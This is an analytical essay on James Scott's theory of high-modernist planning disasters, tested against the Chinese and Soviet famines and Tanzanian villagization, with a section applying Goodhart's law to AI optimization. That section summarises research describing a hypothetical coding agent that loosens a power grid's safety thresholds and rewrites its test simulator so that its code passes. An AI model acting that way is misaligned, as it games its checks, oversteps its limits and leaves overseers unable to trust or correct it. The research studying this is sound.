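# Did High-Modernist Disasters Require Authoritarian Power and a Weakened Civil Society?

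## What did James Scott say made planning disasters possible?

James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), tried to explain why some large government schemes to improve people's lives ruined them instead. Scott (1936–2024) was a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University who spent much of his career studying peasant societies in Southeast Asia. The worst disasters he discusses are the Great Leap Forward in China, the collectivization of farms in Russia, and the campaigns that forced farmers into planned villages in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. He also discusses milder cases, such as Brasília, the capital Brazil built from scratch in the late 1950s.

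Scott argued that planners go wrong because they ignore what local people know, and that their mistakes grow into catastrophes only when a coercive state imposes the plan on people who cannot resist it. He compared the protection that democracy gives citizens with the economist Amartya Sen's better-known argument that elections and a free press prevent famine. Both arguments are about history, so historical evidence can count against them. They also bear on whether societies can safely let AI systems pursue measurable targets and trust that somebody will notice and fix what goes wrong, though neither man's argument was about AI.

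### Scientific forestry

Scott opens with forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials feared a shortage of wood and a fall in revenue. He says, admitting to slight exaggeration, that the crown was interested in only one number, the revenue it could extract in timber each year. Nobody could estimate that number well. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast across a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree, then subtracted the leftover nails from the number they started with to count the trees of each size. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained and drew up tables, which let a forester estimate the yield of a whole forest from a few field tests.

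Scott calls this kind of achievement legibility, the simplification of people, land and activity into forms that a central authority can record and control. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers are other examples. Such simplifications leave out most of what they describe. The tables omitted the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the bark they made into medicine, and the grazing.

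The foresters then remade the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to one, the Norway spruce) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success and reversed the decline in the wood supply. The second grew badly. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. The first crop had drawn on soil built up by the old mixed forest. By clearing away dead wood, the foresters had removed the habitat of the insects, birds and mammals that helped to rebuild that soil. Rows of identical trees also suited pests and fell together in storms.

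Two details matter for the argument about democracy. The damage took about a century to show clearly, far longer than any official's career, so even a forester with every reason to correct it would have seen nothing to correct for decades. Unorganized resistance also kept the forest from fully matching the plan, because people living nearby went on grazing animals and taking firewood despite the rules.

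Those neighbours had practical knowledge that the tables lacked. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for this know-how, which people gain from local experience and a central plan does not record. He illustrates its importance with the work-to-rule strike, in which workers bring production almost to a halt by following the official rules exactly, because the rules alone are not enough to run a factory.

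High modernism extends the forester's ambition to a whole society. It is an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society and nature on scientific lines. Scott distinguishes it sharply from science, whose prestige its adherents borrowed. They liked straight lines and assumed that what looked neat was efficient. They came from both left and right, and Scott's examples include Lenin, the Shah of Iran, the architect Le Corbusier, the New York planner Robert Moses and Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania.

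### The four elements

In his introduction, Scott traces the worst episodes to a combination of four elements and claims that all four are "necessary for a full-fledged disaster."

The administrative ordering of nature and society, or legibility on a national scale, gives a government the capacity to act. Officials cannot move a district's farmers into new villages until they know roughly who the farmers are and where they live. Scott considers such tools unremarkable, since the register that helps a state pay welfare benefits could also help it round up a minority.

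Scott argues that high-modernist ideology supplies the desire for large-scale social engineering but does no great harm by itself. In parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, it "could spur reform". He says that everyone now alive has benefited from some of the nineteenth-century schemes, and that doctors and public-health engineers who could have saved millions of lives were often defeated by prejudice and vested interests.

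An authoritarian state supplies the determination. Its rulers can use force on the population without facing free elections, independent courts or an open press. The mixture becomes "potentially lethal", in Scott's phrase, only when this element joins the other two. War, revolution, depression and struggles for national liberation make such a state more likely, because emergencies provide an excuse for emergency powers and discredit the previous government.

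The last element is a prostrate civil society, one too weak to resist the state's plans. Civil society means the associations, unions, churches, newspapers and informal networks through which people can organize apart from the state. The upheavals that bring authoritarian rulers to power also tend to break these up, so authoritarian rule and a weak civil society often occur together. That makes it hard to tell from the history whether both contribute to planning disasters.

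Scott states the theory differently in the introduction and in chapter 3. Chapter 3 lists three elements instead of four, but this is mostly a change in counting, since he combines the administrative ordering and the ideology into one. Two other differences matter more. In chapter 3 he attributes "many of the most tragic episodes" of modern state development to the combination, which leaves room for tragedies with another origin, while the "all four" of the introduction leaves none. He also replaces the authoritarian state with "the unrestrained use of the power of the modern state", which might describe an elected government for a time, or in some territory. Scott himself remarks that wartime mobilization turned Britain and the United States into "directly administered societies", and he counts late colonial regimes, some of which answered to parliaments in Europe, among the likeliest sites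 for social engineering.

In chapter 3, Scott also hints that the two political elements have different effects. A utopian vision "goes wrong" when rulers with no commitment to democracy or civil rights hold it, and "goes brutally wrong" when their society cannot mount a determined resistance. On this version, coercion is enough for a bad outcome, and a weak civil society makes it a terrible one. The two versions agree only if "full-fledged" and "brutally wrong" mean the same thing.

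### Why plans fail, and why some failures become catastrophes

After listing the elements that made the disasters possible, Scott turns to why the plans failed, which he treats as a separate question. Readers who merge the two questions will misjudge the evidence. He argues that every plan is schematic and depends on informal habits and improvisations that it cannot create, so a plan that ignores or suppresses them stops working. This explanation does not involve dictatorship. A city council or a private company can make the same mistake, and Scott says that large-scale capitalism standardizes and simplifies as much as the state does, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay".

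Scott's four elements explain why a failure that might have been stopped early continued until it had ruined or ended many lives. The people who suffered could not make the planners stop. An ordinary planning failure in a democracy is therefore consistent with Scott's argument, but a catastrophic one would count against it.

The two explanations overlap at one point, because a coercive state can suppress the informal practices that would otherwise keep a bad plan tolerable. Farmers told to plant at the wrong time still get a harvest if they can quietly ignore the instruction, but they may not if guards make them follow it. Authoritarian power can therefore make a plan's failure worse as well as longer.

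*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that Scott puts the blame in the wrong place. It compares his list of conditions to an account of wildfires that names dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist, and adds, "One of these things is not like the others!" The reviewer wants a critique of authoritarianism first and of legibility a distant second, and accuses Scott of holding that all order is false. That accusation goes too far, since Scott says he is making no blanket case against bureaucratic planning or high modernism, and denies that he is arguing against the state as such. The objection that authoritarianism matters more than the other conditions is stronger. Conditions can all be necessary and still differ greatly in how much they explain, and legibility is now so common among states that it can hardly explain why a few of them produced disasters.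 The theory's explanation therefore rests on the coercive state and the prostrate society, which a comparison with democracies can test.

### The liberal barriers and the parallel with Sen

If the political elements are what make planning deadly, a society without them should be safer. Scott names three obstacles to high modernism in liberal democracies.

Scott describes three restraints on planners. The first is the belief in a private sphere that the state may not enter, which planners have respected because of their own values or because they feared a political backlash. The second is a private economy, together with liberal economists' belief that an economy is too complex for any administration to manage in detail. The third, which he considers by far the most important, is working representative institutions through which a society that objects can influence the state.

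Scott draws here on Sen's argument about famine. Rulers do not go hungry, and they are unlikely to learn of a famine or respond to it promptly unless their position gives them a strong reason to. A free press and free assembly publicize hunger, and where there are elections, politicians who want to stay in office have a strong reason to prevent it. Scott argues that, in roughly the same way, planners in a democracy must adjust their schemes to local opinion or risk being "undone at the polls".

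The mechanism, democratic feedback, has two parts. Rulers and the public learn about a harm (the information effect), and rulers have a reason to stop it because they face political or legal consequences if they don't (the incentive effect). Either part can fail alone. A government may know about a harm but have no reason to stop it, for instance when the victims cannot vote or are few and unpopular. It may also want to stop a harm but not know it is happening, as with the spruce.

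Scott claims less for the barriers to high-modernist schemes than some of his readers do. He says representative institutions have thwarted the schemes' "most draconian features", so the less draconian ones may have gone ahead. He also offers little evidence. His comparison with Sen takes up a single paragraph and includes no case of a democracy stopping a plan, and he says he does not intend to examine the obstacles in detail. To save space, he cut a chapter in an early draft on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency he calls the granddaddy of all regional development projects. That chapter would have been a natural test of what high modernism does under an elected government.

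### What would refute the claim

Scott claims that each of his four elements is necessary for a full-fledged disaster, meaning that no such disaster occurs without it. He does not claim that the four together always produce one. An authoritarian, high-modernist state that did its people no great harm would therefore not refute him, but a full-fledged disaster that lacked one of the elements would. Such a case would refute only his claim about the missing element. For example, a disaster under a dictator in a country whose unions and churches were still strong would show that a prostrate civil society is unnecessary, but it would not show whether dictatorship is necessary.

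Studying only disasters, as Scott mostly does, is a reasonable way to look for such a counterexample, provided one looks at disasters of every political origin. He chose his central cases to illustrate the combination, so finding it in them is no surprise. A looser claim is that elected governments with a lively civil society cause such disasters much less often. A single exception would not refute this claim, and it is probably more useful to anyone designing institutions. Testing it requires comparing how often and how badly each kind of government fails, which is more work than finding one exception.

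Whether Scott's theory holds depends on what counts as a "full-fledged disaster", a phrase he never defines. His introduction ranges from tragedies that he measures in "lives lost and lives irretrievably disrupted" to cities that "have failed their residents". If Brasília is a full-fledged disaster, it is a counterexample to the theory, because an elected president built it. If a disaster must kill millions, the theory is much easier to defend, but it does not cover Tanzania, which Scott places among the great human tragedies of the century. Worse, if the phrase is left undefined, a defender can dismiss every democratic counterexample as not quite full-fledged, so this report uses three grades of harm.

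- Mass death: the policy causes excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normal for the place and time, in the many thousands or more. The Great Leap Forward and Soviet collectivization belong here.
- Forced displacement or bodily harm on a large scale: the policy drives thousands of people from their homes, or injures, sickens or sterilizes them, without mass death. The Tanzanian villages are mainly a case of this.
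- Costly failure: the policy wastes money, land or years and leaves people poorer or worse housed, but a later government can repair or compensate most of the damage. Brasília fits here, and so do the spruce forests.

A policy that causes several of these harms is classified by the worst one, whatever its planners intended. The claim that disasters require authoritarian power and a weakened civil society is almost certainly false for costly failures, since elected governments often waste money on bad plans. For mass death, the claim is bold and interesting. The answer is hardest to predict for displacement and bodily harm, and it matters a good deal, because a democracy that reliably avoids famine may still bulldoze a neighbourhood.

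### Proxies, Goodhart's law and AI

The Prussian forester's timber yield is an early example of a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the goal that matters. People use proxies because they can seldom measure what they want directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states the problem with proxies formally. Let M be the measure, V the real goal and π a policy, that is, a way of choosing actions. Even if M and V go together in past data, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V, because the past data come from a world in which nobody was yet trying to increase M.

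Economists and social scientists know this as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), quote the British economist Charles Goodhart's original claim that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He had monetary policy in mind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Strathern later generalized the point to say that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The same work applies this idea to the standard tests AI developers use to compare their systems. Once developers train a system on material that includes the test questions, a high score reveals little about how it will handle anything new.

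The law describes a tendency, and the harm it causes varies widely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the results depend on the gap between measure and goal. Optimizing the measure stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization first stops helping and then makes things worse, because a very high score is more likely to reflect a large error than a good result.

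*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models something close to the history of the spruce forest. A person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve those attributes only by reducing the others. In the paper's example, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the objective because they are easier to measure. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off without limit under fairly general conditions, roughly that gains in any one attribute have diminishing value and that the neglected attributes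 can fall far enough.

The result changes if the person can step in and revise the objective at regular intervals. If each revision names the attributes that matter most at that moment, improvement is guaranteed in the model for as long as some attributes matter more than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the conditions that the robot must not squander resources, change the world too fast for people to react, or hinder their ability to adjust its objective.

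Many people who are relaxed about imperfect objectives rely on something like this. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* responds to the worry that AI will push easily measured goals far past the point where they track what people want. Its first objection is historical precedent, starting with the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems that George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s. Institutions have had powerful tools for maximizing narrow quantities ever since, and most have survived. How reassuring that is depends on why they survived. If firms and ministries survived because someone caught the errors, it matters who caught them and whether they could do it again.

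Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept the optimistic half of this, writing that most known cases of an AI system exploiting a flaw in its objective have been benign and that designers can usually change the objective. Their concern is a very capable system that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. They attribute the risk to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", and in their model a suitable limit on the system's capability averts the catastrophe and still leaves a useful system. Their main theorem assumes that learning how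 good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. They acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption only in part. Even so, their argument closely parallels Scott's. He thought that earlier rulers did less damage partly because they lacked the means, which legibility gave their successors.

So the safety of AI-mediated optimization, in which states or companies use AI systems to choose actions that raise a measured quantity, depends heavily on whether people can correct the objective in time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one person sees the state of the world and bears the loss when it gets worse, so that person already has the knowledge and the motive to correct the objective. Governments need institutions to provide both, and Sen's argument is about those institutions. Scott's prostrate civil society has lost the power to adjust the objective. Companies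 are even harder to correct, because the people their systems harm are often not their customers and have no vote on who runs them. Those people have to act through a regulator, a court or a newspaper.

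## How did coercive states turn planning errors into mass death?

The Great Leap Forward led to the deadliest famine on record, and few cases fit Scott's account as closely. China's Communist leader, Mao Zedong, began the campaign in 1958 to multiply the country's farm and factory output within a few years. Its farming methods were bad and the harvest fell. Poor harvests rarely kill tens of millions of people, but this one did, mainly because of how the state took grain from the villages and because officials who admitted that grain was short risked their careers and sometimes their freedom.

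### From false reports to famine

By the late 1950s Chinese farmers had lost most of the usual ways of surviving a bad year. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe a system in which collective farms stored the harvest and the government banned private grain stores and private trade. Families ate in communal kitchens and could not move to a district with more food, so only the state could help them if a harvest failed.

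The party had also frightened the officials who ran this system. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of its policies, disliked what he heard, and turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and took away their jobs and freedom. Many were local officials, and objecting to the state's grain collections was one of the main reasons for the label.

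The surviving officials competed to prove their loyalty by reporting record harvests. They called the most spectacular claims "satellites", and the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed hundreds of articles celebrating them. He and Wu cite an estimate that the reports overstated national grain output by 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959. Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* puts the true 1958 harvest at about 198 million tonnes, which implies a claimed harvest of around 370 million. As Goodhart's law describes, reported yields stopped being a reliable measure of the harvest once officials' safety depended on them.

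Meanwhile the real harvest shrank, falling to 137 million tonnes by 1961. Bramall mainly blames policies that made farmers plant too densely, sow less land, grow wheat in fields that used to store water over the winter, and leave their crops to make steel. Using records from county weather stations in Sichuan, he finds that bad weather played only a minor role.

Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain, needs 65 to get through the year, and must give the state 30 percent of the harvest it reports. If its leader reports the harvest honestly, the state takes 30 tonnes and the village keeps 70. If he reports 150 tonnes, the state takes 45, which is 45 percent of the real harvest, and the village keeps 55, 10 fewer than it needs. The village can spare only 35 tonnes, so any report above about 117 leaves it hungry.

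The national figures moved in the same direction. He and Wu cite research showing that the state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13 percent. Its share of the harvest was therefore about 60 percent larger.

Local officials had promised grain that did not exist. Rather than admit they had lied, they accused farmers of hiding it. Officials searched homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations. They also beat people to death for suspected hoarding or for trying to flee to the cities, according to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*. Some farmers were hiding grain, as villages had long done to keep it from tax collectors. Bramall notes that fewer people died where local leaders understated the harvest, let people eat unripe crops, or planted potatoes as a reserve.

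Mao was warned before the worst of the famine. In July 1959, at a party conference in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticized the Leap. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only high-level leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. Mao denounced him and removed him from office, and the party began a new purge of officials who shared his doubts. Other leaders replied that any shortages were due to lax enforcement of collective farming. The state collected its grain in October and November, so it could still have lowered the 1959 quotas. Peng's warning had the information effect of democratic feedback without an election or a newspaper, but the incentive effect was reversed, since Peng lost his post for speaking up and Mao would have lost face by believing him.

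Village stores from the 1959 harvest ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. In the counties that He and Wu studied, the average death rate was between 10 and 13 per thousand in ordinary years, then 18 in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961. The state protected the cities first. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda 2011) reports that in Anhui, the worst-hit province, the urban death rate rose by 260 percent and the rural rate almost eightfold. China also exported about twice as much grain in 1959 as in 1957, to repay Soviet loans and buy machinery.

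The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It sent workers back from the cities to the farms, trimmed urban rations, allowed households to store and cook their own food again, and sometimes ignored the black market. The 1960 harvest was still bad because farmers were weak and had eaten the seed. In 1961 the government finally sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, began importing food, and used up thirty million tons of reserves. Those reserves would have fed about 180 million people for a year at the official minimum ration for an inactive urban adult, about 165 kilograms a year.

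The Chinese Communist Party never told the public what had happened. Meng and colleagues describe propaganda campaigns that blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and another campaign in which the party let peasants punish village leaders.

### Why estimates of the death toll differ

Scholars' estimates of the famine deaths in China run from 16.5 million to 45 million. Nobody counted these deaths at the time, so researchers estimate how many people died in all and subtract the number who would have died without the famine. Much of the disagreement is about that second number. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand a year lowers the estimated famine toll over three years by about two million.

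Ó Gráda, an economic historian who studies famines, uses this point against the historian Frank Dikötter, whose book *Mao's Great Famine* estimates 45 million deaths. Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda thinks the rate just after the revolution was about 25 and could hardly have fallen so far in under a decade. County records do give rates close to Dikötter's for ordinary years, but they would also do so if they missed many deaths. Ó Gráda also objects that Dikötter started from another scholar's estimate of 32.5 million and added about half as much again, based on gaps between party archives and published local histories. Specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million deaths.

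The sources may understate or overstate the number of deaths. Families often failed to register babies who died, which lowers the count. Dikötter trusts the archives because he thinks officials gained nothing by reporting extra deaths, but Bramall answers that they exaggerated deaths to get their grain quotas reduced. Researchers also have to decide how to account for children who would have been born without the famine, some of whom would have died in infancy.

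Politics also affects estimates of the death toll. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, who estimated 36 million deaths, cannot publish his book *Tombstone* in mainland China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities* describes Chinese writers who play down the famine, though few if any mainstream historians believe their claims. About 30 million is a reasonable central estimate for the Great Leap, and even the lowest serious estimate is easily large enough to count as mass death.

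### Quotas that could not adjust

Meng and colleagues argue that false reports cannot be the whole explanation, because a quota based on honest but outdated figures can also starve people. They start from a puzzling fact about China in 1959 and 1960. Death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, where one would expect famine to be less severe. This pattern did not hold in ordinary years.

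Because official harvest figures for the Leap were suspect, they estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to output in other years. Their main sample covers 19 provinces. They then checked the pattern in 511 counties with the 1990 census, treating an unusually small number of survivors born around the famine as a sign of severe famine. Counties with better growing conditions had lost more of the children born around then, even compared with other counties in the same province.

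They attribute the pattern to how the state set quotas. The government fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the figures were at least two years old. The government also took a larger share from productive regions, because it wanted everything beyond what the farmers needed. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons. Harvests are normal four years in five and 20 percent lower in the fifth, and the government chooses quotas that would give everyone the same amount on average.

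| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year the richer farming region starves while the city eats as well as ever. The total harvest is still 336 tons, enough to give each of the three places 112. People die because the quota does not change when the harvest does. This happens even though nobody in the example lies and the planner wants everyone to eat equally.

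To measure the effect of the quota system, Meng and colleagues estimated how much the government would have expected each province to produce and subtracted the province's actual output. Death rates rose with this gap. For a province with no gap, their model predicts a death rate of 10.3 per thousand, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine. They conclude, from what they call a crude calculation, that the quota system caused between 32 and 43 percent of the famine deaths. If every province had faced the same average gap, the model predicts a death rate close to normal, so the concentration of the shortfall in some regions mattered a great deal.

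Meng and colleagues' claim that the countryside had enough food overall is less secure. They estimate an average of 2,329 calories per person per day after the 1959 collection, almost three times the 804 they think people needed to avoid death. Using county records, He and Wu find that farmers in the famine years kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person on average, or about 1,600 calories a day at Meng and colleagues' conversion rate. Bramall finds that rural Sichuan had only 133 kilograms per person in 1959, below the 200 he considers subsistence. Sichuan had more deaths than any other province and is missing from Meng and colleagues' main sample. Ó Gráda adds that the food supply looks much worse if the official tonnage included husks. The dispute is partly about harvest data and partly about how little a person can live on, but the finding that productive regions suffered more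 does not depend on settling it.

Meng and colleagues also suggest why a government might want fixed quotas. Local officials, who knew the size of the harvest when Beijing did not, sometimes understated it to keep grain and sometimes overstated it to impress. They had less to gain from a false report if quotas did not respond to that year's figures, but this also meant that a true report of a failed harvest did not lower the quota.

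### Ambition and fear among officials

Mao relied on provincial officials to collect grain, and provinces with similar orders took very different amounts. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to explain the difference by officials' prospects of promotion. The party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members, and above both was the Politburo, with only about 20 people. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, argues that most Politburo members had been guerrillas or had taken part in the party's Long March of the 1930s, so a full member without that past had little hope of joining them. An alternate member could still hope to become a full member, and so had more reason to impress Mao by collecting more grain.

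Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members took about 3 percent more excess grain than those under full members and had about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. They concluded that political rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate. These numbers are no longer safe to use because the *American Political Science Review*, which published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Meng and colleagues had cited the result as a complement to their own, so adding the two percentages together would be a mistake.

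In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) returned to the question by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, assuming they were otherwise alike. The difference in grain collection near the line was three times the average difference between the two groups. This gives some support to the idea that ambition mattered, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, and the journal refers readers to a critique by three other scholars.

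He and Wu look at fear instead, using records of how many people were purged as rightists in 1,389 counties. In counties with more victims, the state took too much grain more often, and officials exaggerated harvests more often and by larger amounts. He and Wu use earlier campaigns against other groups to check whether some counties were simply more violent than others. They also compare counties by when the Communist army took control of them. Counties taken just after a cutoff date had more purge victims and, later, more famine deaths than those taken just before it.

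The effect on deaths is modest. The predicted death rate in a famine year is 26 per thousand in a county with 55 victims and 28 per thousand in one with 226. He and Wu think this is an underestimate, since local histories tend to understate the number of victims. Their study is a working paper and covers only the counties whose records survived censorship. Comparing counties also cannot measure the fear that the campaign spread equally everywhere, which may have been most of the fear it caused.

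### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

China's leaders had a Soviet precedent to learn from. Joseph Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms in 1929, despite resistance discussed in the next section, and the state then demanded more grain than the disrupted farms could spare. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate by the historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft that up to 6.5 million people died across the Soviet Union. In Ukraine, where people call the famine the Holodomor, about 3.9 million of 31 million people died, or one in eight, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), which summarizes the historian Anne Applebaum's book on the subject. More than nine in ten of the dead had lived in the countryside. In 1957 Mao himself warned party members against "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain.

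Historians agree that Soviet policy caused the famine but disagree about whether Stalin meant to kill Ukrainians. The case for a planning failure is that the famine also struck Russian regions along the Volga, and that it killed a larger share of the population in Kazakhstan, where the state was forcing nomadic herders to settle. Moscow also reduced Ukraine's grain quota more than once in 1932 and returned some grain in the spring of 1933. Davies and Wheatcroft think that Stalin's policies were brutal and mistaken but that he did not set out to starve the country.

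The case that the government targeted Ukrainians rests on what it did once it knew people were starving. In late 1932 it blacklisted Ukrainian villages that missed their quotas and cut off their supplies of manufactured goods. In January 1933 it stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a neighbouring region with many Ukrainians, to look for food, a decision that an ordinary planning error cannot explain. It was arresting Ukrainian cultural and party figures at the same time.

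The famine most plausibly began as a planning disaster that Stalin then knowingly made worse in Ukraine because he saw Ukrainian peasants as a political threat. Ó Gráda warns against being too quick to call famines genocides, but the travel ban is strong evidence that the rulers knew about the famine and did not want to help. If so, the Soviet case only partly fits Scott's theory, because by early 1933 the problem in Ukraine was no longer that a well-meaning planner lacked information.

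### Tanzania

In Tanzania, President Julius Nyerere meant well but still used force. He wanted scattered farmers to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water and farmers could work some of the land together. Few people moved voluntarily, so in 1973 he made moving compulsory. By 1976 officials, soldiers and militia had moved at least five million people, sometimes burning or pulling down houses to prevent families from returning. Many of the new villages were far from people's fields or on poor soil.

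All four of Scott's elements were arguably present in Tanzania. The government planned villages from maps, believed in modern farming on tidy plots, allowed only one political party, and had already brought the trade unions under its control. It had also disbanded an association of self-governing villages in the Ruvuma region in 1969. Food production fell during the villagization campaign, partly because of drought, but no famine close to the scale of China's followed.

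This does not refute Scott, who never called the four elements sufficient, but they cannot explain why some of his disasters killed millions and others did not. Scott's own answer is that the Tanzanian state was relatively weak and unwilling to use Stalin's methods, and that its farmers could run away, smuggle crops and drag their feet. On this view, each element comes in degrees, and Tanzania had less of the last two, authoritarian power and a weakened civil society. That is probably right as far as it goes, but it is hard to test, because a defender could explain the absence of any disaster by saying that the elements were not present to a great enough degree.

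A coercive plan is most likely to kill on a huge scale when it takes the means of survival from people who cannot hide or replace them. The state took grain from peasants in China and Ukraine, and animals from Kazakh herders. Officials in Tanzania took people's homes and disrupted their planting, but they did not go from house to house removing food. When harvests fell short, the Tanzanian government bought grain abroad and accepted foreign aid, whereas China in 1959 was exporting grain and denying that anyone was hungry. Nyerere's village program was at least as ambitious and ideological as many schemes that killed people, so ambition and ideology are a poor guide to how deadly a plan will be.

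### Is authoritarianism the whole explanation?

Authoritarian power does not fully explain the deaths, because places under the same dictator suffered unequally. Mao, Stalin and Nyerere could all ignore or punish anyone who objected, and the reviewer who compared Scott's list to a wildfire with an arsonist in it would say that everything else only made the disasters worse. But during the famine under Mao, death rates changed only modestly in Shanxi and Jiangxi, while Bramall gives 1960 rates of 54 per thousand in Sichuan and 69 in Anhui.

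Researchers disagree about where these differences came from. Ó Gráda finds that poverty and the size of the harvest shortfall explain about half the variation between regions. He notes that China was probably the poorest country in the world in the 1950s, and that a country twice as rich would have had more room for the same mistakes. Meng and colleagues point to the gap between expected and actual harvests. Bramall emphasizes local officials. He reasoned that if Beijing and the provincial capitals decided who starved, deaths should be highest in fertile counties with good transport, where grain was easiest to collect. He found no such pattern within Sichuan and concluded that the behaviour of each county's officials was decisive. Meng and colleagues did find that fertile counties suffered more, in other provinces. Both could be right if Sichuan's officials differed more from one another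 than officials elsewhere did.

The reviewer could fairly reply that a cause common to every place may have made the deaths possible in all of them, even though it cannot explain the differences between them. Local officials could starve a county only because its people had no newspaper, court or vote to use against them. He and Wu's purge figures also suggest that differences in coercion explain some of the differences between places.

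Changes over time are harder for the reviewer to explain. The same party ruled China before, during and after the famine. When regional harvests failed in 1954, it sent relief, though not in proportion to the losses. After 1961 it took a smaller share of the harvest, about 10 percent in 1965 compared with almost 30 percent in 1960, and it kept the share below 20 percent for the next twenty years. Output per person fell by 5 to 10 percent several times in those decades without another famine. China remained a dictatorship throughout, and an exceptionally violent one in the late 1960s, but its rulers had dropped the extreme farming policies and left the villages more grain. Dictatorships do not always learn from a famine, however, since the Soviet Union had another major one in 1946–47.

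Legibility and ideology also helped turn planning errors into mass death. Beijing could collect grain from almost every village, and a new railway made it easier to take grain out of Sichuan. But it did not learn how much each village had grown until a year or more later. The government had enough information to tax people but too little to feed them, so better information might have saved lives if someone had been willing to act on it. Ideology made that less likely, because leaders who were certain that collective farming worked took reports of hunger as evidence of hoarding or disloyalty.

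The reviewer is therefore right about which element did most to stop the government from correcting itself, but wrong to treat the others as minor. Most dictatorships in most years do not starve millions of their people. China in 1959 differed because a very poor country was carrying out a radical plan, with quotas that took the food before anyone had checked the harvest. Sen, who contrasted China's famine with independent India's record, thought that a free press and an opposition would have forced a change of policy. They would have had to do so quickly, because Peng spoke in July 1959 and the state collected the grain that autumn, which left about four months to prevent most of the deaths of 1960.

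## Was a weakened civil society needed as well as a coercive state?

Scott describes the prostrate civil society as "closely linked" to the authoritarian state, and the two usually appear together. Separating their effects requires comparing dictatorships that pursued much the same plan in societies that differed in their ability to resist. The collectivization of farming comes close to such a comparison. Between 1929 and the early 1960s, Communist governments in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe pushed peasants to merge their farms into large ones that the state could control. Merl argues in *Collectivization and the Construction of Socialist Agriculture (1944–1992)* that Stalin demanded the same approach across Eastern Europe and ignored large differences between the countries. Yet nearly all Soviet peasants ended up on collective or state farms, while most farmland in Poland and Yugoslavia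 stayed in private hands.

### The Soviet revolts of 1930

Soviet peasants fought collectivization openly. Manning (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of "the Extraordinary Measures," January-June, 1928*, reports that the political police recorded 2,581 incidents of rural unrest in 1928, when the state was already seizing grain, and 12,763 in 1929. The tsar's police had recorded 3,228 in 1905, a year of revolution. In 1930, as officials forced whole villages into collective farms, there were 13,754 mass disorders and 13,794 terrorist acts, mostly in the first five months. Viola (1998), in *Peasant Rebels Under Stalin*, estimates conservatively that more than 2.5 million people took part in resistance during the 1920s and early 1930s.

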